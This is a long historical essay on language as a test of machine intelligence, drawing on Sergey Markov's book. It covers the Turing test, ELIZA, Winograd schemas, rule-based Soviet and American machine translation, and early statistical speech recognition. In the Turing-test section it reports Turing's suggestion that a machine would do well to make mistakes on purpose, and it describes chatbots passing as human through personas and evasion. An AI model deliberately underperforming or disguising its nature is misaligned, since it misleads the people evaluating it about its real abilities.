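# Sergey Markov's history of machine translation, speech recognition and language models

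## Markov's book and the use of language as a test of machine intelligence

Sergey Markov is a Russian machine learning specialist who directs the development of AI technology at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. He wrote a Russian-language history of AI, «Охота на электроовец. Большая книга искусственного интеллекта» ("The Hunt for Electric Sheep: The Big Book of Artificial Intelligence"), whose title plays on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* Language is a large part of any such history because translation was among the first tasks people tried to give computers, and conversation has been used since 1950 to test whether a machine is intelligent.

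Machine translation is the use of a computer program to translate text from one human language to another. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting the next one. Most recent language models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through examples. A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people.

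Markov wrote SmarThink, a chess program that won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004 and the Commonwealth of Independent States championship in 2005. He also founded the popular-science site XX2 ВЕК ("22nd Century"). He leads research on Sberbank's neural networks, including the chatbot GigaChat and the image generator Kandinsky, according to *Эпоха разумных систем* ("The Age of Intelligent Systems"), a 2025 interview in the Belarusian magazine Наука и инновации. An undated Sber company page, *Machine Learning R&D Department*, lists him as managing director of a department whose work includes language processing and speech synthesis. In a July 2026 column for the Russian magazine Эксперт, Markov writes that he contributed to the technology that took over part of the work of the bank's call-centre operators.

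Markov has two better-known namesakes. Sergei Markov is a political scientist, commentator and former member of the Russian parliament. Andrey Markov, a mathematician who died in 1922, gave his name to the Markov chain, which was later used in speech recognition and language modelling.

Markov's opinions here come from the interview and the column, not the book. Many authors treat the 1970s as a classic AI winter, but Markov told Наука и инновации that he regards the whole scheme of booms and "winters" with some irony. In his telling, the decade produced the first convolutional neural networks (the design behind much of modern image recognition), SRI, the Stanford Research Institute, got leading results in speech recognition and the understanding of dialogue, and it was mostly public attention that shifted.

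### Why language and not chess

Chess was long the favourite test of machine intelligence, but as Markov's own program shows, a chess engine can beat nearly everyone alive and do nothing else. The rules of chess fix in advance everything that can come up in a game, so a programmer can build for that alone, whereas conversation has no such limits.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, made the use of language the basis of a test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. The messages are typed so that looks and voice don't affect the result, because Turing wanted to draw a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities.

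Turing's sample questions cover a range of subjects. The interrogator first asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the hidden party declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it takes about thirty seconds to answer 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing later points out that a machine in this game would do well to make such mistakes on purpose. The interrogator then poses a chess problem. Turing wrote that question and answer can introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", so chess is now one topic in the test rather than the whole of it.

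The case for using language as a test is that any intellectual task can be put in words, and answering well takes knowledge and reasoning as well as grammar. A machine that can hold an open-ended conversation on any subject has therefore given evidence of general intelligence. Turing claimed only that success would count. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the imitation game because it is so unlike a person, so failure proves little.

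Markov makes a similar argument from an engineering perspective. He told Наука и инновации that large language models have become the building blocks of agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps. Developers train the model to include special control commands in its text, and these commands call outside tools. He compares this to how most people multiply five-digit numbers with pen and paper or a calculator rather than in their heads. If a system can run other programs by writing, its skill with text lets it do much more than converse. Asked whether such systems think, reflect and plan, Markov answered "in a certain sense" and pointed to their ability to build chains of reasoning.

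### How far conversation gets without knowledge

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that good answers need knowledge. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed this as early as 1966 with ELIZA, a program whose best-known script plays the kind of psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's statements as questions.

ELIZA's method is simple enough to follow by hand. The program scans the input for keywords, each with a rank, and picks the highest-ranked one. Each keyword has patterns that split the sentence into pieces and templates that reassemble some of them. Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The pattern looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The third piece is "hate", which the program inserts into a template to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the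 same with a nonsense verb. When it finds no keyword, it gives a stock reply such as "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark by the user.

People still confided in the program. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He had the program play a therapist because a therapist can act as though he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the reply has a purpose and supplies all the knowledge in the conversation.

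The chatbot Eugene Goostman also had a character that excused its mistakes. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen presented it as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa writing in his second language, which explained both the gaps in its knowledge and its odd English. In June 2014 the University of Reading ran a contest at the Royal Society in London, with five-minute conversations, and 33% of the judges took Goostman for human. The organisers, who had set the pass mark at 30%, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. They took that figure from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Turing was forecasting the state of the art at the end of the century, and his paper does not set 30% as the point at which a machine counts as intelligent.

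So a program can win over a lenient judge in a short chat by dodging questions. This weakens the test more than the idea behind it, because both programs succeeded by avoiding questions that required knowledge. The natural fix is to ask questions that a program can't dodge.

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a language test of machine intelligence in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They took its form from an example by Terry Winograd, who wrote an early program for understanding English: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Grammar allows either reading of both sentences, and only the verb differs, so neither word order nor the nearest noun gives the answer away. The reader has to know that councils hand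 out permits, worry about public order, and might turn down a group that calls for violence. A program that guesses will be right half the time, and it can't use an invented persona to cover its mistakes.

Translators face this difficulty in practice. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a translator into French must write *il* if "it" is the trophy and *elle* if it is the suitcase, and so has to know which object goes inside the other. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already used ambiguity of this kind to argue against the early hopes for machine translation.

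The Winograd Schema Challenge remained difficult for machines for a few years. In the 2016 contest, the best program got about 58% right. By 2019, after the arrival of language models, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported in *WinoGrande* that a model with extra training on tens of thousands of similar sentences scored 90% on the original set. They doubted that this showed common sense. Some sentences contain words that are associated with the right answer in ordinary text, and a model can learn the association without reasoning about the sentence. In a 2023 retrospective, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Vid Kocijan and colleagues discuss what the episode taught researchers about surrogate tasks, the small tests that stand in for some larger ability. A machine that has read far more than any person may have another way to answer a question that people can answer only by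 reasoning.

This shows that a fixed list of sentences was a poor test of common sense, not that today's models lack it. It also supports Turing's use of a live interrogator, who can change the subject.

### The Turing test in 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the game in close to its original form in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. A random guess would therefore be right 50% of the time, and the figures are not comparable with Goostman's. One group of participants consisted of students, and the other came from an online pool. Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA as a baseline.

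| System | Instructions | Share of games in which interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | its script | 23% |
| GPT-4o | without a persona | 21% |

The top figure means that interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human well over half the time. By Turing's own standard, GPT-4.5 passed comfortably. LLaMa's 56% was not reliably different from chance, which also counts as a pass because the interrogators could not tell it from the person.

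The lower rows make it harder to read the result as a measure of intelligence. The persona was a page of instructions to play a somewhat introverted young person who knows internet culture and writes in slang. Without it, GPT-4.5's score fell by half, though the model and its knowledge were the same. ELIZA, which has no knowledge of the world, did about as well as GPT-4o, which can explain a wide range of subjects in several languages. Interrogators relied heavily on small talk and on whether the other party felt like a person. In five minutes of that kind of conversation, style matters a great deal, and being too helpful can reveal that the other party is a machine.

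The test still measures something. ELIZA's method is not enough to keep up the persona through five minutes of arbitrary questions, as its 23% result shows. But a system can now be indistinguishable from a person in a short chat without being generally intelligent, and a longer game with expert interrogators would be closer to the test Turing's argument requires.

Most researchers have switched to benchmarks made up of separate tasks. The main one for Russian is MERA, which Alena Fenogenova, Markov and colleagues introduced in *MERA: A Comprehensive LLM Evaluation in Russian* (2024). It has 21 tasks for text models. One is a Russian set of Winograd sentences, and another imitates a Turing-test interview in which the model must keep track of what came earlier in the dialogue. Others cover school-exam questions, quiz-show questions, arithmetic and program code. The organisers keep the answers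 to the main test sets private so that developers cannot train on them, and they had people do the tasks for comparison. In early 2024 the open models they tested were still far behind those people. Such benchmarks lack the open-endedness that made conversation attractive as a test, but they show where a model fails and do not require it to fool anyone.

### Whether the words mean anything to the machine

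In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that a machine might do everything one could ask of it in words and still understand none of them. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese, but when sheets of Chinese writing come in, he uses the rules to choose which shapes to send back. The rules are so good that readers outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet he understands nothing he writes. Searle says that a computer running a program likewise handles symbols by their shape, and that no amount of this would give it knowledge of what they are about.

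The reply to Searle that has held up best is that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of rules, records and worker. Searle is one part of that system, doing the job of a processor, and nobody expects a processor to know Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. There would then be no system apart from him, and he would still not understand Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it looks, because someone who had memorised such a rule book would have two sets of abilities that barely interact. If he said in English that he understood no Chinese, that would tell us little about the abilities he uses to follow the rules.

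Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If "intelligence" means what a system can do, the room is intelligent, and the argument is about something further, such as understanding or consciousness, that no test of behaviour, including language, could settle.

Ned Block challenged the point about ability in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up its next line. It would pass the test but have, in his phrase, the intelligence of a toaster. The argument is hard to fault logically, but such a machine could not be built. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a conversation of a hundred words would have 10^100 versions, and the observable universe holds around 10^80 atoms. Any real machine that passes must therefore produce its answers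 from something far smaller than a list of them, by exploiting some regularity in language or in the world.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the argument that bears most directly on language models. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a model trained on text can't learn this relation, because it receives only the expressions and a relation can't be learned from one side alone.

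To illustrate their argument, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, studies the patterns for a long time, and then cuts in and answers in place of one of them. Its replies work for gossip about the sunset. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus will have nothing useful to offer, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and knows only which words tend to follow which.

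One counterargument is that people write about a world that has structure, and some of that structure comes through in the text. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a small version of this idea in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a GPT-type network to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. It almost always chose a legal move. The researchers then found that they could work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The network had therefore built a representation of the position from form alone and used it to predict moves.

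Othello is a tiny world whose moves completely determine the board, whereas English text does not completely determine the world it describes. Bender and Koller could also fairly object that a model of the board does not connect a system to any actual board. But they claimed that a system cannot learn meaning from form at all, and the Othello result makes that strong claim hard to defend. Their argument also applies to fewer models than it once did, because they restricted it to systems that learn from form alone, and many current models train on images and the results of their own actions as well as on text.

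### What cannot be put into words

The remaining claim is that any intellectual task can be posed in words. Turing secured this partly by definition, when he set physical abilities aside, but it is doubtful that they can be separated so cleanly from intelligence. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. It is hard, for example, to explain over the telephone how to tie a shoelace. A surgeon's manual skill and a mechanic's ear for an engine also seem to involve intelligence in the ordinary sense.

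Some researchers have dropped words from the test. The ARC Prize Foundation built a set of game-like environments without instructions. At the launch, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all of them, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

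When Наука и инновации asked Markov which field AI would transform within three to five years, he named robotics as the "hottest" point. His reason was the new vision-language-action models, which combine ordinary language, sight and a machine's movements in one internal representation. With these, he said, developers saw for the first time a way to build truly general-purpose robots. Language is still part of such a system, but as one of three channels. A person can give the robot an order in plain words and watch what it picks up, which ties words to things in the way that Bender and Koller found missing from text.

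## Translation by hand-written rules: the Georgetown–IBM experiment and Soviet research

Rule-based translation uses a dictionary and grammar rules written by hand. The program looks up each word of a sentence and finds one or more possible translations, along with codes that specify which rule to apply and what to look for in the neighbouring words. Depending on what it finds, the program picks a translation, leaves the word out or changes the word order. It can handle only the cases that the people who wrote its dictionary and rules foresaw.

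The American mathematician Warren Weaver set off research on machine translation with a memorandum in 1949. For the next few years researchers worked only on paper and with punched cards.

### The demonstration of 7 January 1954

Leon Dostert, who had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran the language institute at Georgetown University in Washington. He went to the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, as a sceptic and left wanting a small experiment instead of more theory. IBM provided its new 701 computer and a programmer, Peter Sheridan. Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin, a linguist, worked out the rules. John Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructed the system from their later accounts. It had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, with word stems and endings counted separately.

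Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences carefully and put only the words in them into the dictionary. Most of the sixty or so sentences were short statements about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". About a dozen dealt with politics, law and other general subjects. There were no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so a program translating into English has to add "the" and "a" in the right places. Garvin mostly avoided this by choosing sentences that needed few articles.

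At IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine printed the English translations. The story made the front pages under headlines like "Electronic brain translates Russian". Dostert told reporters that a machine could not yet turn a Russian book into an English one, but that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". He also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. More modestly, he called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers made their first short flights.

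### One sentence through the six rules

The journalists' favourite sentence was *Velichina ugla opredelyaetsya otnosheniem dliny dugi k radiusu*, which means that the size of an angle is given by the ratio of arc length to radius. The machine's translation began "Magnitude of angle is determined by", and the last column of the table shows how the program assembled the whole sentence. The program split most nouns into stem and ending and treated each part as a separate entry. An entry could carry three codes. The first identified the rule to apply, and the other two were signals for the rules of neighbouring entries.

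| Entry | Possible English | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *velichina* | magnitude | no choice to make | magnitude |
| *ugl-* | coal / angle | the next entry has code 222, for the second choice | angle |
| *-a* | of / nothing | no code 23 before it, so first choice, moved in front | of angle |
| *opredelyaetsya* | is determined | no choice to make | is determined |
| *otnosheni-* | relation / the relation | the next word has code 25, for the second choice | the relation |
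| *-em* | by / nothing | no code 23 before it | by the relation |
| *dlin-*, *-y* | length; of | no code 23 before the ending | of length |
| *dug-*, *-i* | arc; of | no code 23 before the ending | of arc |
| *k* | to / for | the next entry has code 221, for the first choice | to |
| *radius-* | radius | no choice to make | radius |
| *-u* | to / nothing | *k* has code 23, for the second choice | nothing added |

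The last row shows why the codes were useful. The ending *-u* can mean "to", but the preposition *k* has already supplied that word, so code 23 stops the program from printing it twice.

The program could choose between "coal" and "angle" by spelling alone, regardless of the sentence's topic, though newspapers made much of the choice. Russian has two separate words with different endings, *ugla* ("of angle") and *uglya* ("of coal").

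Other choices were tailored to the demonstration sentences. The verb *yavlyaetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using a code assigned to the preceding word. It correctly produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" because Garvin had given the name Vladimir the code for "appears". The program would have mistranslated a sentence in which the verb followed "Vladimir" but meant "constitutes".

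Hutchins doesn't consider the demonstration a fraud, since the program did run and apply its rules. With a bigger dictionary it could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same pattern ("X is produced by Y methods"), but this would not have worked for the general sentences. The Georgetown researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then dropped it. By then it had served its purpose as publicity. Through the National Science Foundation, the CIA gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million later.

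### Troyanskij's translating machine

Petr Troyanskij, a Soviet teacher and inventor, had applied for a patent on a translating machine in September 1933, before electronic computers existed. The French engineer Georges Artsrouni patented a mechanical dictionary the same year, but Troyanskij planned the whole process of translation, as Hutchins shows in *Two precursors of machine translation*.

Troyanskij's machine was a sloping desk with a wide belt that carried a dictionary in six languages. An operator moved the belt until the right word appeared in an opening, and a camera recorded its translation on tape together with a grammatical code. Troyanskij took the codes from Esperanto, an invented international language, because its word endings mark grammar consistently.

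He divided the work into three stages. In his 1947 essay, he showed how they fit together with an example that starts from a French sentence meaning "The Party perishes if it begins to hide its mistakes".

1. A person who knows only French reduces each word to its dictionary form and adds a code. *Périt* ("perishes") becomes *périr-as*, with the Esperanto ending for the present tense. *Erreurs* ("mistakes") becomes *erreur-ojn*, which marks a noun as plural and as the object of the verb.
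2. The machine replaces the French words with Russian ones and keeps the codes, which gives *pogibat'-as* and *oshibka-ojn*.
3. A person who knows only Russian turns these into the normal forms *pogibaet* and *oshibki*.

An editor then polished the text. The people at either end still had a lot of work to do. In this example, the French *il* came through the machine as *on* ("he"), and the Russian speaker had to change it to *ona* ("she") because the Russian word for "party" is feminine. Troyanskij also left the operator to choose between the meanings of ambiguous words. For *kosa*, the belt listed all three meanings: a plait, a scythe and a spit of sand.

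Troyanskij approached the Academy of Sciences in 1939, and in 1944 a meeting of linguists and engineers rejected his idea as impossible. He died in 1950 without building the machine. Soviet researchers began publishing his proposals only in 1956, when they already had their own translation programs.

### The BESM and the Steklov Institute

Dmitri Panov, who directed the Soviet Institute of Scientific Information, visited IBM in New York in early 1954 and apparently saw the Georgetown program. According to Hutchins, Panov's survey of the field that October persuaded the KGB to support research, so intelligence services in both the United States and the Soviet Union were soon backing machine translation. Panov's group used the BESM, a large computer at the Academy of Sciences, to translate from English into Russian, with Izabella Bel'skaya as chief linguist.

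Three members of the group described the experiments in a paper included in the CIA's *Soviet Documents on Electronic Computers* (1957). The experiments began in January 1955 and produced their first translations by the end of the year. The dictionary held 952 English and 1,073 Russian words. Since the machine worked on numbers, each letter became a two-digit code, and the machine stored "short" as 0526280721. If the program couldn't find a word, it cut off an ending such as *-ing* or *-ed* and searched again.

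To translate a word with several meanings, the program ran a series of yes-or-no checks on the neighbouring words. For "many", it first checked whether the previous word was "how", and if so chose *skol'ko*. If the previous word was "as", it chose *stol'ko*. Otherwise, it chose between two other Russian words by checking for a preposition before "many" and a noun after it. In "very much", it left "much" untranslated.

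This resembles Garvin's method, but the BESM dictionary also recorded grammar, such as the gender and declension of each Russian noun or the conjugation of each verb. The program analysed the English and built the Russian in separate steps. The group could therefore add vocabulary for new subjects without inventing new codes for each sentence, and Bel'skaya even tried literary texts. But the paper claimed more than the dictionary could support. It held that grammar and vocabulary were enough to determine the sense of every word in a sentence, and that a program could translate technical texts without human revision.

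Aleksei Lyapunov and Olga Kulagina, mathematicians at the Steklov Institute in Moscow, were more careful. In a 1955 article on the New York demonstration, which appeared in Czech as *Elektronické překládání* (1956), they noted that the program took 2,400 instructions and needed five to eight seconds per sentence. They estimated that harder texts would require about a hundred rules of this kind and feared that the program would become too large and slow. They wanted machines with a large memory and only simple arithmetic, and they aimed to translate scientific texts, not literature.

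Their own group translated French mathematics into Russian. Kulagina's second system, FR-II, was in experimental use in the early 1970s. Igor Mel'čuk printed samples of its output in *Исследования по автоматическому переводу (1970—1974 гг.)* ("Research on Automatic Translation"). FR-II built a tree showing which word in the French sentence depended on which, then rearranged it into one that Russian grammar allows. This let it handle relations between words far apart in the sentence, which the Georgetown rules couldn't.

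FR-II still could not identify nonsensical translations. The French phrase *comme nous venons de le voir* means "as we have just seen", but *venir de* can also mean "to come from", so the program also produced a version that read roughly "as we come from this to see". Its grammar gave it no basis for choosing between the two, though a mathematician could cross out the absurd one and follow the argument.

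### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

In 1951, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first person employed to study machine translation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, not just a long way off. In his example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

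"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Every reader of the story immediately picks the enclosure, knowing that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. A dictionary doesn't list such facts, and the sentence has the same grammar with either meaning. Looking at more of the text doesn't help much, since the writer had no need to mention the sizes.

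A rule that "pen" near "box" means a playpen would fail on "The pen was in the box", where "pen" much more likely means a writing instrument. Other pairs of words would need other rules. Bar-Hillel considered giving the machine an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary but dismissed the idea as fantasy, because people know an unlimited number of facts and can infer new ones when they need them.

The argument was right about the systems of its day, and it contradicts the BESM group's claim that grammar and vocabulary are enough to determine every meaning. Bar-Hillel went too far when he extended it to every imaginable program, since current language models handle the sentence easily. He still saw a use for machine translation and recommended that machines and human translators share the work, which is close to what Troyanskij had planned.

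### The ALPAC report

By the early 1960s the American agencies funding the research wanted to know what results it was producing. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its report, *Languages and Machines*, came out in November 1966. Khlyustova's *From the Magnetic Drum to the Babylonian Fish* gives the same date, but some accounts date the report to 1964, the year the committee started work.

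ALPAC found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. Most of the trouble came from post-editing, in which a person corrected the machine's output, because this used up the time and money the machine was supposed to save. The committee also found no shortage of translators. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended spending on tools for human translators and on basic research in linguistics instead.

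A 1971 test of SYSTRAN, the US Air Force's Russian–English system, supports the point about post-editing. Mel'čuk reports that the editor of the translated text had to change every sentence and 35% of the words. The editor worked at 400 words an hour, slower than the 450 a human translator managed on the same text from scratch.

One of the committee's arguments was unfair. The committee compared recent output from Georgetown with sentences from the 1954 system, saw that the old ones needed no correction, and took this as a sign of failure to progress. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program was built around a small range of sentences, whereas the later systems had to translate texts their developers had not chosen. ALPAC also looked mainly at the needs of American agencies, which wanted Russian science in English. A country with two official languages has far more to translate. Some readers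 will also accept a bad translation if it is quick and cheap. Euratom, the European atomic energy body, was still using a Russian–English system in the 1970s that produced such translations.

American funding for machine translation nearly stopped for about a decade, but work continued in Moscow, Grenoble, Saarbrücken and Montreal, which gives some support to Markov's irony about AI "winters". The researchers who carried on could either try to give programs a fuller account of meaning or choose subjects in which meaning caused little trouble.

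### Mel'čuk and the model of meaning and text

In a survey written in 1974, the Moscow linguist Mel'čuk sorted translation systems into generations. The first, in the 1950s, translated from one particular language to another almost word by word and mixed the facts of grammar into the program. The second, in the 1960s, separated the grammar from the program and translated by analyzing sentence structure, as FR-II did. He argued that a third generation would have to treat meaning as formally as the second treated syntax.

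His Meaning–Text model treats a language as a set of rules that link texts to formal descriptions of their meaning, in both directions. To translate, a program uses the first language's rules to turn a text into a description of its meaning, then the second language's rules to turn that description into a new text. Linguists can then describe each language once, instead of writing new rules for every pair of languages.

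Fixed combinations of words show the benefit most clearly. The Russian equivalent of "heavy smoker" uses *zayadlyi* ("inveterate"), and translating "heavy" word for word would describe the smoker's weight. Mel'čuk and his colleague Alexander Zholkovsky described such combinations with "lexical functions", such as *Magn*, which means "to a high degree". The English dictionary lists "heavy" as the *Magn* of "smoker", the Russian dictionary lists *zayadlyi* as the *Magn* of *kuril'shchik* ("smoker"), and the program transfers only the function from one language to the other.

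The work was enormous, because someone had to write all this down for every word. Mel'čuk admitted that he knew of no system, even among the newest projects, that translated through a true representation of meaning. The model would not have solved Bar-Hillel's problem either. It can describe both senses of "pen" precisely, but a description of English doesn't include the fact that toy boxes don't fit into writing pens.

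Raimund Piotrowski's Speech Statistics group, also in the Soviet Union, wanted a method that needed far fewer resources. It built dictionaries from word frequencies in particular fields, did only partial grammatical analysis and accepted that people would have to correct the results. Mel'čuk thought his own approach had more promise in theory. Counting words in real texts later became the basis of statistical translation.

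### METEO and the narrow subject

The Université de Montréal had one of the most advanced systems in Mel'čuk's survey. The system kept its English and French parts fully separate and was meant for parliamentary speeches and government reports. The group's great success came with weather forecasts, which Canada has to publish in both languages. Its METEO system began translating them for the public in 1977, and versions of it continued until 2001, at a rate that reached tens of thousands of words a day.

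Weather forecasts suit hand-written rules unusually well. They use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, often without a verb, as in "Cloudy with occasional showers". Most of the usual ambiguity is absent, because in a forecast a "shower" is always rain and a "front" is never a line of battle. The dictionary therefore needs only one French word for "shower", *averse*. Restricting the program to forecasts in effect gave it the knowledge that Bar-Hillel had found missing.

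When a sentence didn't fit METEO's grammar, perhaps because of a typing error or an unusual remark, the system passed it to a human translator instead of attempting a translation. The translators were mostly glad not to have to translate the rest, since translating forecasts was dull and people rarely stayed long in the job.

The same group then tried its methods on aircraft maintenance manuals. The subject was still technical, but the vocabulary was far larger, and the manuals were full of strings of nouns like "fuel pump pressure warning switch", which a translator can put into French only by knowing how the nouns relate to each other. The work was too expensive, and the project ended in 1981.

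## Learning from data: speech recognition and statistical translation

The Montreal group gave up on translating aircraft manuals because people had to write every rule by hand. Researchers in speech recognition had the same problem, and in the 1970s some of them began to estimate probabilities from recordings and text instead. In the late 1980s a group at IBM applied the same method to translation. A statistical translation program estimates probabilities from texts that people have already translated, then chooses the most probable output.

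### The noisy channel

A speech recogniser receives a sound signal A and looks for the words W that the speaker most probably said. In mathematical notation, it wants the W with the highest P(W | A), the probability of the words given the sound. This is hard to estimate directly because no two recordings are alike, but Bayes' rule turns it around:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the W that maximises P(W) × P(A | W). The acoustic model supplies P(A | W), which measures how well the words fit the sound. The language model supplies P(W), which measures how likely a speaker is to say those words.

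Suppose a recogniser is choosing between two phrases that sound almost the same. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Fit with the sound | Probability of the words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise speech | 0.002 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| wreck a nice beach | 0.003 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

"Wreck a nice beach" fits the sound better, but "recognise speech" wins by about 67 to 1 because people say it far more often.

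Frederick Jelinek led the IBM group. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he writes that he and his colleague Lalit Bahl immediately saw speech recognition as a noisy-channel problem because both had written their theses on information theory. That field studies how to recover a message distorted by a noisy channel, such as a bad telephone line. In speech recognition, the message is the speaker's words, and the channel is everything between the speaker's mind and the recorded signal.

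### From *Eugene Onegin* to n-grams

The mathematician Andrey Markov counted sequences in a text long before anyone needed P(W). He wanted a real example of events that depend on one another, so in 1913 he went through 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, leaving out the hard and soft signs, and marked each as a vowel or a consonant. The chance that a letter was a vowel depended a good deal on the letter before it. Vowels made up 43% of all the letters, but 66% of those that followed a consonant and only 13% of those that followed another vowel.

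Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did the same with words in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He copied a random word from a book, turned to another page, read until he found that word again, and copied the word after it. Repeating this with each new word gave him text that began "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the text as a whole is meaningless. In 1951 Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter, compared with 4.75 if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely.

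An n-gram model applies this idea to sequences of n words. A trigram model (n = 3) estimates the probability of each word from the two before it and multiplies these probabilities to get P(W). To estimate the probability of "beach" after "a nice", a program counts how often "a nice beach" occurs in a large body of text and divides by the count for "a nice". If the counts are 3 and 200, the estimate is 0.015.

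Most word sequences are rare. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, and no collection of text contains more than a small part of them. A valid trigram may therefore have a count of zero. Any sentence containing it then has a probability of zero, and the recogniser will get that sentence wrong however clearly the speaker pronounces it.

Jelinek's group dealt with this by smoothing, which mixes the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter sequences. Suppose the text never contains "the harbour froze", but "froze" makes up 1% of the words after "harbour" and 0.01% of all words. With invented weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the smoothed estimate is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0001, or about 0.003 instead of zero.

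### Audrey and Vintsyuk's method

The first speech recognisers had no language model. Bell Laboratories' Audrey, built in 1952, recognised the digits zero to nine. According to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, it got 90% of them right, but only when its inventor spoke. Its electronics filled a rack six feet high.

Later programs stored a recorded template for each word and looked for the one closest to the new recording. They cut the signal into overlapping slices of about 20 milliseconds and described each slice by a list of numbers, mainly the strength of the sound at different pitches. But people rarely say a word at exactly the same speed twice, so the template and the new recording usually have different numbers of slices. Stretching the whole recording evenly doesn't help much, because a speaker may lengthen the vowel but not the consonants.

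Taras Vintsyuk, at the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, published a solution in 1968. I. B. Tampel (2015) explains it as a landscape in *Автоматическое распознавание речи* ("Automatic Speech Recognition"). The slices of the template run along one side of a rectangle and those of the new recording along the other. The height at each point is the difference between the two slices that meet there. If both recordings are of the same word, a valley runs roughly along the diagonal, and the program searches for the path from corner to corner with the lowest total height.

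The program doesn't have to try every path. The cheapest way to reach a point must come through one of three neighbours, so the program fills in the rectangle step by step:

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

Here d is the height at a point and D is the lowest total along any path to that point. Suppose each slice is a single number, the template is 2, 5, 3 and a slower speaker produces 2, 2, 5, 5, 3. The path matches both 2s to the template's 2 and both 5s to its 5, so the total difference is zero. Mathematicians call this way of building up a solution dynamic programming.

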